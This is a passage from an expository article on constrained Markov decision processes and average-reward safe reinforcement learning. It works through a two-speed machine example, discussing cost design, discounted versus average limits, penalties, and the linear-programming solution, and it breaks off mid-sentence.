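# Constrained Markov decision processes for safe reinforcement learning, with model-free methods for long-run average reward

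## Background: decision processes, long-run averages and cost limits

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty, in which a decision-maker tries to maximize reward while keeping one or more expected costs under stated limits. The model comes from operations research, where the costs included network delays and warehouse shortages. It is now a standard way to state a safety requirement in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

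### States, actions and policies

Without the limits, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ next. At each time step, the decision-maker, called the agent, observes the state, picks an action and collects the reward. The next state is then drawn at random according to $P$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

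A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state, while a randomised policy spreads it over several. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step, so the sequence of states is a Markov chain whose long-run behaviour one can calculate.

A very small example is enough to show most of the ideas in this field. A machine is either cool or hot at each step, and its operator can run it at two speeds:

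| Action | Reward for the step | Chance that the next step is hot |
|---|---|---|
| fast | 1 | 0.5 |
| slow | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The next state depends only on the speed, not on the current temperature. Suppose the operator runs the machine fast on a share $f$ of all steps. The average reward per step is then $f + 0.5(1-f) = 0.5 + 0.5f$, and the share of hot steps is $0.5f + 0.1(1-f) = 0.1 + 0.4f$. Always running fast earns 1 per step and leaves the machine hot half the time, while always running slow earns 0.5 and leaves it hot a tenth of the time. If heat did no harm, the operator would always run fast.

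### Adding a cost and a limit

A CMDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$ to each step and a limit $d$ on the average cost. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the long-run average reward of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ for its long-run average cost. The problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d .$$

With several costs there are several inequalities, one for each. A policy that satisfies all of them is feasible.

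Suppose each hot step of the two-speed machine costs 1 and the limit is 0.2. The average cost is then the share of hot steps. Always running fast has an average cost of 0.5, which exceeds the limit. Always running slow has an average cost of 0.1, which meets the limit, but it earns half as much reward. The best feasible policy runs fast on one step in four.

Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024) give a more realistic example in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*. A wireless sensor sends readings to a server. At each step it can transmit a packet or hold it in a queue. The chance that a transmission succeeds depends on the power used and the current condition of the radio channel, through a function that the sensor does not know in advance. The state consists of the channel condition and the queue length. The reward is one if a packet gets through and zero otherwise,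 the cost is the power used, and the limit is a cap on average power. A sensible policy would wait for a good channel unless the queue has grown too long.

The designer decides what counts as reward and what counts as cost. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, mention a version of wireless transmission control that minimises average power subject to a limit on average delay. Papers also differ in the sign of the constraint. Yu and colleagues require the long-run average of a constraint function $g$ to be at least zero, and setting $g = d - c$ turns their form into the one above.

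### From operations research to safe learning

Constraints entered the theory of Markov decisions through linear programming, the maximisation of a linear function under linear inequalities. The standard method for MDPs was dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state given the value of the states that follow. This state-by-state method fails when total cost is limited, because the choice in one state can leave less of the limit for others. Derman and Klein (1965), in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, showed that finite-horizon problems can be written as linear programs, and that many side constraints can then be added without special difficulty.

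In 1972, Derman and Veinott's *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under linear constraints. Earlier solutions had covered only processes in which every deterministic stationary policy leads to at most one self-contained group of recurring states, and the new algorithm removed that restriction. Hordijk and Kallenberg's *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (1984) treated average reward and found that in the general case an optimal policy is randomised and changes over time. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* brought together the theory for a single controller with several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput. Later papers on safe learning cite it for the framework.

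Papers on safe reinforcement learning did not immediately adopt the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, report that García and Fernández's 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning listed explicit constraints as one of four families of safety criteria. The others were worst-case guarantees, measures of risk such as variance, and a group of remaining criteria that included the probability of ruin. Work by Geibel and Wysotzki in 2005 was an early example of the constrained approach. Kushwaha and colleagues now describe the CMDP as the prevalent formalism, and Wachi, Shen and Sui call the constrained criterion a prevalent approach.

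To standardise research on safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without unacceptable errors, Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that a designer who subtracts a penalty for danger from the reward cannot tell beforehand what size of penalty corresponds to the intended safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With this proposal, OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments that keep the reward and the costs separate.

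### Three ways to add up reward

Most of the learning theory for CMDPs concerns episodic tasks or discounted rewards. Yu and colleagues note that the average-reward case remains less well understood, although it describes continuing tasks directly. The choice among these three common objectives affects which policies count as safe.

In the episodic setting, the environment returns to its initial state after $H$ steps, and the agent maximises the expected total reward $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\big]$. Video games are the usual example, since the player starts again after winning or losing. In the discounted setting, the process never ends, and a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The agent maximises $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\big]$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about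 0.35, and one fifty steps ahead by about 0.005. Aggarwal and colleagues give the example of finance, where inflation lowers the value of future money.

The average-reward objective gives every step the same weight:

$$J_r^\pi(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_T \,\big|\, s_1 = s\,\big]}{T}.$$

This quantity is called the gain. The average cost has the same formula with $c$ in place of $r$. The average criterion suits systems that run without a natural end or resets and are judged by their steady-state performance. Chen and Nanda (2025), in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, give queueing and network scheduling, inventory control and manufacturing as examples. The wireless sensor is another, because nobody resets the channel and power used next month counts as much toward the battery or the electricity bill as power used today. Using the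 average also avoids having to choose $H$ or $\gamma$, which may not correspond to anything in the task.

Yu and colleagues observe that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the same bound on average cost. For example, suppose the two-speed machine starts cool, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the discounted cost is multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to put it on the same scale as an average. A policy that picks fast with probability 0.3 at every step has a discounted cost of 0.198, within the limit of 0.2, but its long-run hot share is 0.22, over the limit. The difference comes entirely from the cool first step, which the discount weights heavily. A policy that changes over time can exceed the limit by much more. Running slow for thirty steps and fast from then on gives a discounted cost of about 0.105 but an average cost of 0.5.

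### Gain, bias and mixing

Averaging over an infinite future erases anything that happens only once, including the advantage of starting in a good state. Bias is the quantity that keeps track of it. For a policy with gain $J^\pi$, the bias of state $s$ is the expected sum of all differences between the actual reward and the gain:

$$h^\pi(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r(s_t,a_t) - J^\pi\big)\;\Big|\; s_1=s\right].$$

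If the chain cycles and this limit does not exist, one averages the partial sums instead. As Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020) explain in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*, a plot of the expected total reward against the number of steps $T$ approaches a straight line whose slope is the gain and whose intercept is the bias.

The same definition applies to cost. If the two-speed machine always runs slow, its average cost is 0.1 per step. A hot start costs 1 in the first step and an expected 0.1 per step afterwards, so the expected total over $T$ steps is $0.1T + 0.9$. For a cool start, the total is $0.1T - 0.1$. The biases are therefore 0.9 and −0.1. The span of the bias, written $\mathrm{sp}(h)$, is the largest difference in bias between any two states, which is 1 here. It measures how much the starting state can change the expected total reward or cost in the long run.

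The span depends on the policy. If the operator runs the machine fast when it is hot and slow when it is cool, a machine that is hot now is more likely to be hot later, and the span rises to $1/(1-0.4)$, or about 1.67.

Bias also links the average to the discounted objective. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines the optimal bias as the limit, as $\gamma$ rises to 1, of the optimal discounted value minus $J^*/(1-\gamma)$, where $J^*$ is the best gain. In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes*, Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2019) show that, for a fixed $\gamma$, the optimal discounted value multiplied by $1-\gamma$ differs from $J^*$ by at most $(1-\gamma)$ times the span of the optimal bias. A discounted method can therefore approximate the average-reward problem if the span is modest and $\gamma$ is close enough to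 1. This bound applies to the best reward in a problem without constraints and does not cover a separate cost.

An MDP is ergodic if, under every policy, every state keeps recurring and the influence of the starting state eventually fades. Each policy then has one stationary distribution $\mu^\pi$, the long-run share of time in each state, and its gain is a single number rather than one for each state. Aggarwal and colleagues state that the distance between the distribution over states after $t$ steps and the stationary distribution is at most $C\zeta^t$, for some constants $C > 0$ and $\zeta < 1$.

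The mixing time is the number of steps after which the starting state has little influence on where the process is. The two-speed machine is ergodic, since both states are always possible next. At a constant speed it mixes in one step. Under the perverse policy above, the influence of a hot start is multiplied by 0.4 at each step and falls to about one percentage point after five. A furnace that took hours to cool would mix much more slowly, and a learner would need correspondingly longer to estimate a policy's average cost. Ergodicity is a strong assumption because it must hold under every policy, including bad ones, and many real systems have a state from which some policies never return.

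### The Bellman equation without a discount

Most learning methods look for the best policy through an equation for action values. In the average-reward setting without constraints, Wei and colleagues write it as

$$J^* + q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v^*(s'), \qquad v^*(s) = \max_{a} q^*(s,a).$$

Here $q^*(s,a)$ is the relative value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. An agent that always picks the action with the largest $q^*$ earns the best gain. If we consider only rewards, the two-speed machine has $J^* = 1$, $v^* = 0$ in both states, $q^* = 0$ for fast and $q^* = -0.5$ for slow. The negative value means that one slow step causes a one-time loss of half a unit of reward.

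Adding the same constant to every $q^*$ value gives another solution with the same ranking of actions. This lack of a unique solution causes the difficulty in learning.

The Bellman operator is the right-hand side of the equation, treated as an operation on a guess for the values. In the discounted setting it multiplies $v^*$ by $\gamma$, which makes it a contraction. Applying it to two different guesses shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated updates from any starting guess converge to the unique solution at a known rate. Without the discount, a guess that is too high by 5 everywhere is still too high by 5 after the update. Chen and Nanda state more generally that the average-reward operator is not a contraction in any norm. On the two-speed machine, starting from zero, the discounted updates with $\gamma = 0.9$ give 1, 1.9, 2.71 and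 so on towards 10, while the undiscounted updates give 1, 2, 3 and so on, growing without bound.

The values grow, but the differences between states do not, so one remedy is to measure error by span, which ignores a constant added to every value. In that measure the operator can contract. Chen and Nanda use a sufficient condition from the textbooks. For any two state-action pairs, the total variation distance between their next-state distributions (the largest difference in probability that they give to any event) must stay below 1. The largest such distance is the contraction factor, which is 0.4 for the two-speed machine. The condition is hard to meet in larger systems because it fails if any two state-action pairs have no possible next state in common, such as those of a robot at opposite ends of a corridor. *Achieving $\varepsilon^{-2}$ Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a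 New Contraction Principle* (2026) constructs a different measure, equivalent to the span up to constant factors, in which a Bellman operator contracts under the paper's own assumption.

D. J. White proposed another remedy in 1963, which is to subtract the value of a fixed reference state at every update. On the machine, this holds the iterates at 1, which is the gain. Dewanto and colleagues warn that the method may diverge when it updates states one at a time, as a learning agent must, rather than all together. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, had difficulty with reference states in experiments on a queueing task. They proposed algorithms that need no reference state and estimate the gain from the same prediction error that updates the values.

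Even the step size, the weight given to each new observation, needs more care than in the discounted case. Chen and Nanda show that the natural average-reward version of Q-learning in general fails to converge to any correct solution if all state-action pairs share one schedule of step sizes. The step size for each pair has to shrink with the number of visits to that pair, which discounted Q-learning does not require.

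Continuing tasks also lack resets. In an episodic task, the agent can compute values backwards from the last step, and it gets a fresh start after each episode, however badly that episode went. A continuing task has no last step, and the agent's data are one long trajectory. The agent can learn about a state only by reaching it, and the next policy must start from whatever state a bad policy leaves the agent in.

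A cost limit makes the problem even harder. In the Bellman equation above, the greedy action is fast in both states, which leaves the machine hot half the time. An optimal constrained policy need not be greedy for reward, as Yu and colleagues point out, so arguments that rely on greedy choice do not carry over directly.

### Learning with and without a model

If the agent had the transition probabilities, it could solve a CMDP by computation. Learning methods divide over what to do when it does not. A model-based method estimates the transition probabilities from experience and plans with the estimate. A model-free method learns values or a policy directly. The simplest model-free update takes one observed step, from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ with reward $r$, and adjusts a single number:

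$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \beta\big[\,r + \max_{a'} q(s',a') - \hat J - q(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $\beta$ is the step size and $\hat J$ a running estimate of the gain. No transition probability appears anywhere in it.

Model-free methods are attractive mainly because they store less. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has ten million entries, while a table of action values has ten thousand. Wei and colleagues also note that model-based methods are hard to extend to continuous states, whereas model-free methods combine easily with function approximation, which replaces the table with, for example, a neural network. However, model-free methods have had weaker guarantees, or have needed stronger assumptions to get the same ones.

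### Regret and violation

Two running totals measure how well a learner does over $T$ steps. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraint, whose gain is written $J^*_d$ here. Constraint violation is the total cost minus $T$ times the limit:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J^*_d - r_t\big), \qquad \text{Violation}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(c_t - d\big).$$

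In this basic form violation has a sign, so cheap steps can pay for expensive ones.

Regret and violation don't mean much unless they are read together. The best feasible policy for the two-speed machine earns 0.625 per step. Over 1,000 steps, always running fast gives an expected regret of −375, but it exceeds the cost limit, with a violation of about 300. Always running slow stays within the limit, with a violation of about −100 and a regret of 125.

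Theorists study how total regret and total constraint violation grow with the number of steps $T$. If either grows more slowly than $T$, its average per step goes to zero. The exponent matters in practice. Ignoring constants, a total of order $\sqrt{T}$ after a million steps averages 0.001 per step, and one of order $T^{2/3}$ averages 0.01. For problems without constraints, model-based methods had already reached $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ regret (the tilde hides logarithmic factors) when Wei and colleagues presented two model-free algorithms. One attained $\tilde O(T^{2/3})$ without assuming ergodicity, and the other needed ergodicity to attain $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$.

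## Writing a safety requirement as an average-cost limit

The two-speed machine example had a given cost and limit. Someone who starts from a requirement in words, such as "don't let the machine overheat", has to decide which event incurs a cost, how large that cost is, over what period to count it and how much of it to accept. Each decision affects which policies count as safe.

### Which event costs, and how much

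The simplest cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 for every other step. The average cost is then the fraction of steps spent in unsafe states, which people can discuss without knowing reinforcement learning. For example, an operator can check a limit such as "hot on at most one step in five" against a log and object if it seems too lax.

A designer can also assign the cost to an action instead of its outcome. On the two-speed machine, "hot on at most 0.2 of steps" and "fast on at most 0.25 of steps" allow the same policies, because the hot share is $0.1 + 0.4f$. The two limits are equivalent only while the heat probabilities stay the same. If wear raised the chance that a fast step heats the machine from 0.5 to 0.7, a policy that met the limit on fast steps could leave the machine hot on a quarter of all steps. A cost assigned to hot steps would reflect this increase.

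Defining the cost by outcomes also has a drawback, because the agent controls only its actions. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) studies heating and ventilation in simulated commercial buildings, where the temperature in every zone must stay within a comfort band. Enforcing the band at every step requires a model that predicts the temperature after each possible action, but an average limit does not, because the learner can count the steps outside the band after they happen.

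A cost can also reflect how severe a violation is. In the same simulator, discomfort grows in proportion to the distance from the comfort band up to 5 kelvin, and quadratically beyond that. A cost of 0 or 1 would treat deviations of 0.5 kelvin and 10 kelvin alike. However, averaging graded costs counts one step with a cost of 100 the same as a hundred steps with a cost of 1. A designer who does not consider those two harms equivalent should give them separate limits.

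The unit of cost doesn't matter, because multiplying both the cost and the limit by ten leaves the same policies feasible. A penalty subtracted from the reward is more sensitive to the scale of the cost. In one experiment in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent explored an environment with holes, and when the experimenters lowered the cost assigned to a hole, they had to raise the penalty weight to get similar results.

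### Over what period

A discounted limit mostly covers the beginning, as the policy that ran slow for thirty steps and then fast showed. The gap between the discounted and the average cost can be much wider than it was there. Suppose a policy causes no cost for 200 steps and a cost of 1 at every step after that. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted cost, again multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is

$$(1-0.99)\sum_{t=200}^{\infty} 0.99^{t} = 0.99^{200} \approx 0.13 .$$

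This policy has a long-run average cost of 1, the worst possible, yet it would satisfy a discounted limit of 0.2. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023) warn in *ACPO* that discounted costs steer learning algorithms towards policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term.

For a stationary policy in an ergodic process, the two measures do come together as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the bias tells us how fast. Let $J_c$ be the policy's average cost and $h$ its cost bias. The expected cost in any state equals $J_c$ plus the expected drop in bias over the next step. Substituting this into the discounted sum makes most terms cancel and leaves

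$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big] - J_c = (1-\gamma)\big(h(s) - \bar h\big), \qquad \bar h = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}[h(s_t)] .$$

Here $\bar h$ is a weighted average of the bias in later states. Both $h(s)$ and $\bar h$ lie between the smallest and the largest bias, so they differ by at most the span $\mathrm{sp}(h)$. The discounted and average costs therefore differ by at most $(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sp}(h)$.

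If the two-speed machine starts hot and always runs slow, its discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 0.19 and its average cost is 0.1. The gap of 0.09 is just within the bound of 0.1.

A discounted method can enforce an average limit if the discounted limit is tightened by the largest gap the bound allows. No stationary policy on the machine has a span above about 1.67, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a discounted limit of 0.183 is enough to guarantee an average of at most 0.2. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted limit would have to be 0.033, which no policy can meet, because even a machine that starts cool and always runs slow has a discounted cost of 0.09.

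Larger spans make the remedy impractical. We can turn the 200-step example into a stationary policy by giving each of the first 200 steps its own state, followed by a costly state that lasts forever. The average cost is 1 from every starting state, so the bound still applies, but the span is 200. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 2, which is useless for costs between 0 and 1. Lowering it to 0.01 would require $\gamma = 0.99995$, and discounted algorithms may not work well at such values. Agnihotri and colleagues report that Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard discounted algorithm, did poorly on average-cost tasks even with a large discount factor.

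A policy can also meet an average-cost limit while violating a discounted one. A cost of 1 per step for 200 steps and 0 afterwards has a long-run average of 0 but a discounted cost of about 0.87. If harm in the first weeks of operation matters most, a discounted limit or a limit over a fixed period describes the requirement better.

### How much to allow, and with how many limits

On the two-speed machine, no policy can meet a limit below 0.1, and a limit above 0.5 has no effect. Between these values, each extra 0.01 of permitted hot time lets the best policy earn another 0.0125 per step. This rate, 1.25 units of reward per unit of cost, is the shadow price of the constraint. Estimating it before choosing a limit is useful because it shows how much reward a stricter limit would give up.

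A limit close to the lowest achievable cost also makes learning harder. The safest policy has an average cost of 0.1, so the limit of 0.2 leaves a margin (the Slater constant $\delta$) of 0.1. With a limit of 0.11, the margin would be 0.01, and a learner could barely experiment with the fast speed without exceeding the limit.

A system often has several safety requirements, and a single limit on their total cost would let less of one harm offset more of another. Separate limits, as in *ACPO* and *CSPO* (2026), a method for discounted problems, prevent this, but it may be impossible to meet them all at once, even if each is reasonable. Suppose the owner of the machine also demands an average reward of at least 0.7. The operator must then run fast on at least 40% of steps, which leaves the machine hot on at least 26%. No policy can meet both the reward demand and the limit on heat, so somebody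 has to decide which one to relax.

### A limit or a penalty

The alternative to a limit is a fixed penalty, which Ray and colleagues rejected because nobody can know the right size in advance. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same argument about deep learning in general. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. They then used the same 20 values as step sizes for a method that adjusts the weight during training, and 15 of them hit the target. A finer search might well have found a suitable penalty weight, as they acknowledge, but each attempt requires a full training run.

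Their other argument is that a stated limit improves accountability, because it is either met or not, and anyone who relaxes it visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much, but it can pass for routine tuning. This argument is the more durable of the two, since better search could make weights easy to tune but would not make them any easier to audit.

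The case against separate constraints starts from the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that maximising a single reward signal can express everything we mean by goals and purposes. If that is true, a separate limit is an unnecessary complication. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues try to specify exactly what conditions a person's goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) is less favourable to the hypothesis for problems with limits, because combining the rewards with fixed weights is not enough to recover the best constrained policy. The essay also acknowledges that the best policy under constraints may need to randomise, and a company will struggle to justify a random choice to customers or regulators.

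On the two-speed machine, the best feasible policy with one fixed action per state oddly runs fast when the machine is hot and slow when it is cool. Few operators would want this policy, and it earns 0.583 instead of the 0.625 possible with randomization.

A hard limit can also be stricter than the requirement justifies. In the building study, Chen and colleagues scored controllers on a weighted sum in which comfort had a weight of 0.6. They estimated the shadow price of comfort, meaning the loss in the rest of the score from providing it, at about 0.15 in the same units. Because the weight was about four times the shadow price, enforcing the comfort band at every step did as well as the best penalty. A penalty weight tuned on the training buildings did 3.9% worse than the hard limit on 48 unseen buildings, because the shadow price varied between buildings. But when they lowered the weight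 of comfort to 0.006, a penalty beat the hard limit by 28%.

The choice between a penalty and a limit therefore depends on whether the requirement has a threshold that someone is prepared to defend, given the reward lost by enforcing it. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences and proxies with no clear threshold. A limit is the natural form for a requirement such as keeping a bearing below the temperature at which it fails.

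### What an average limit leaves out

Any finite number of accidents adds nothing to a long-run average. An operator could run the two-speed machine fast for a million steps and then follow the best feasible policy forever. The long-run average cost would be exactly 0.2, even though the first million steps would include about 300,000 more hot steps than the limit allows. Even an average limit of zero permits accidents at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever, because the number of accidents grows more slowly than the number of steps.

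An average also ignores how harm clusters. Compare two policies for the machine:

| Policy | Chance of fast when hot | Chance of fast when cool | Hot share | Reward | Hot spells of five steps or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 1 in 625 |
| Clustered | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 1 in 16 |

Both policies are optimal for the CMDP. If damage comes from long hot spells, the clustered policy is far worse, but the formulation does not capture this difference. The designer would have to add the length of the current hot spell to the state and penalize long spells.

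A limit on expected average cost also allows individual runs to exceed it. Suppose an installer must put a machine permanently in one of two rooms, one where it will always be hot and one where it will always be cool. Choosing the hot room with probability 0.2 gives an expected average cost of 0.2, which meets the limit, but one machine in five is hot for its whole life. The definition of safety in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same gap for finite runs, because it limits each policy's expected cost but allows individual runs to exceed the limit.

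If the process is ergodic, every run of a stationary policy has the same long-run average cost with probability one, so a limit on the expected average also applies to individual runs. But ergodicity assumes that nothing irreversible can happen. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption fails in many applications because an agent cannot recover by itself from a catastrophic action.

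Suppose each hot step of the two-speed machine had a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning it out permanently. Both speeds sometimes produce heat, so every policy would eventually destroy the machine, and the long-run average cost would equal the cost assigned to a burnt-out machine. If that cost is 1, no policy is feasible, and if it is 0, because a burnt-out machine is cool, every policy is feasible. Either way, the average is the same for a policy that destroys the machine in a day as for one that keeps it running for ten years.

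### Stricter constraints and their price

Stricter constraints answer some of these objections. Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations and note that those requiring safety with certainty usually achieve more safety and less reward. The two-speed machine, starting cool, shows how quickly the price can rise:

| Constraint | Requirement on the machine | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | Hot share at most 0.2 | 0.625 |
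| Expected cost at every step | Chance of heat at most 0.2 at each step | 0.625 |
| Chance constraint | At most 20 hot steps in 100, with probability 0.95 | about 0.56 |
| Certainty at every step | Never hot | impossible |

Limiting the expected cost at every step rules out the million bad steps at the start without reducing the average reward in this example, but it still permits the two-room gamble.

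A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome. The even policy averages 20 hot steps per 100, but it exceeds 20 in about 44% of 100-step periods. To stay within 20 in 95% of periods, a policy that ignores its history must lower its share of hot steps to about 0.145, which is why its reward is lower. Chance constraints are also hard to optimise directly. One workaround is to limit the expected number of unsafe visits instead, which also limits the probability of at least one unsafe visit because that probability never exceeds the expected number. This substitute can be very cautious. Over ten slow steps, for example, the machine has a 65% chance of getting hot at least once, while the expected number of hot steps is 1.

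Tail-risk constraints also account for how severe the bad cases are. Conditional value at risk, a common measure, is the average cost over the worst outcomes, with the share chosen in advance. Under the even policy, the worst 5% of hundred-step periods average about 28.5 hot steps each. These constraints need a lot of data, because an estimate for the worst 1% of 10,000 runs uses only 100 of them.

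When a process can settle into separate groups of states, a sample-path constraint requires the long-run average cost to meet the limit with probability one. This constraint would forbid the hot room altogether. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* finds that, in many nontrivial problems, its feasible and optimal policies differ from those under a constraint on expected average cost. The follow-up, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, proves that if any policy meets the constraint, stationary policies can come arbitrarily close to the best reward.

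Sample-path constraints also remove an inconsistency. Bellman's principle states that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the plan reaches. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that a problem with an expected constraint can have a unique optimal policy that violates this principle. The two-room example suggests why. Once the machine is in the hot room, its average cost is 1, so the plan would violate the original limit if it were applied again from there. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2012) recovers a form of the principle by letting the constraint change at later states, but the machine in the hot room still has an average cost of 1.

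A safety budget turns a limit on total cost into a check at every step. The agent starts with a budget and subtracts each cost as it occurs. If costs are nonnegative, the total stays within the budget exactly when no cost exceeds what remains. Sauté RL (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state so that the policy can become more careful as the budget runs down. Yu and colleagues describe its reward as becoming minus infinity once the agent exceeds the budget. Tracking the budget enlarges the state space. With a budget of 20 hot steps, the machine's two states become 42, not counting those where the budget has been exceeded. The method also needs a way to avoid cost with certainty, which the machine lacks, and a budget for a finite or discounted total, whereas under a long-run average the agent can always offset excess cost later.

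*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that computes a cost threshold for each step from the remaining budget and time, and replaces any proposed action whose cost exceeds the threshold.

Such a replacement mechanism, called a shield or safety filter, changes the policy's unsafe actions before they reach the environment. Chen and colleagues tested one that moved each action to the nearest one their model predicted to be safe. Early in training, learners without the shield had about 150 times as much comfort loss. By three million steps, however, the shielded learner's energy and carbon costs had worsened, and a learner with an adjustable penalty had the best overall score. That longer comparison used two runs per method. A shield also depends on the accuracy of its model, and it can't help where every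 action carries some risk.

For irreversible harm, Wachi and colleagues cite a 2012 method by Moldovan and Abbeel that does not assume ergodicity and requires the agent to be able to return to its safe starting state. This rules out irreversible actions, including harmless ones.

### When the written cost misses the harm

All these guarantees apply only to the cost the designer specified. If that cost leaves out part of the harm, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still be dangerous, and optimisation tends to make the omitted harm worse.

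Suppose the machine's heat sensor misses 40% of the hot steps that follow a fast step. The intended policy runs the machine fast on one step in four, which makes it hot on 20% of steps, but the sensor records only 15%. A learner that receives only the sensor readings will run the machine fast more often, until the recorded share reaches 20%. It then runs fast on half of all steps, and the machine is hot on 30%. The sensor now misses a third of the hot steps, up from a quarter under the intended policy, so testing it under that policy before training would have understated the error.

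A designer who knows about the fault can restore the intended policy by setting the recorded limit to 0.15. If the fault is unknown, the designer needs a second measurement that the learner does not optimise against, such as an occasional manual inspection. A cost learned from human ratings needs the same check because it can reproduce the raters' mistakes.

Even a correct cost can mislead if the training conditions differ from those in use. In the building study, the learner with the adjustable penalty kept reducing its comfort loss during training, but its loss on held-out scenarios rose from 0.0004–0.0008 per step after 1.2 million training steps to 0.001–0.002 after 3 million. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of constraints, but reply that requirements enforced through penalties do not necessarily carry over to new data any better.

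## Finding the best policy when the dynamics are known

Once the reward, the cost and the limit are set, a designer who knows the transition probabilities can find the best policy exactly with a linear programme, without any learning. Learning methods are designed to find the same solution without those probabilities.

The method is simplest when the process is unichain, meaning that every deterministic stationary policy leads to a single group of recurring states. Every ergodic process is unichain. The results below are for finite unichain processes unless otherwise stated.

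### The linear programme

The occupancy measure of a policy is the long-run share of steps that fall on each combination of state and action:

$$\nu^\pi(s,a) = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{number of steps } t \le T \text{ with } s_t=s,\ a_t=a\big] = \mu^\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

The average reward is then the weighted sum $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\nu^\pi(s,a)$, and the average cost is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$.

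Both sums are linear in the shares, but the average reward is not linear in the policy. On the two-speed machine, always running slow earns 0.5, and running fast only when hot earns 0.583. Running fast with probability 0.5 when hot earns 0.531, less than the midpoint of 0.542. Running fast when hot keeps the machine hot, so halving the probability cuts the improvement over always running slow by more than half. Averaging the occupancy measures of the first two policies does give the midpoint, and corresponds to running fast with probability 0.625 when hot.

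The linear programme therefore treats the shares themselves as the unknowns. Aggarwal and colleagues write it in essentially this form:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\nu}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\nu(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{a}\nu(s',a) = \sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\nu(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s',\\
& \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)=1,\qquad \nu(s,a)\ge 0,\\
& \sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,\nu(s,a)\le d .
\end{aligned}$$

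The equation for each state $s'$ requires the share of time spent in $s'$ to equal the rate at which the process arrives there. Without these equations, the solution would be a machine that is always cool and always fast, which would earn 1 at no cost but cannot exist. The next line makes the shares a probability distribution, and the last line imposes the cost limit.

To read a policy off a solution, one divides each share by the total for its state:

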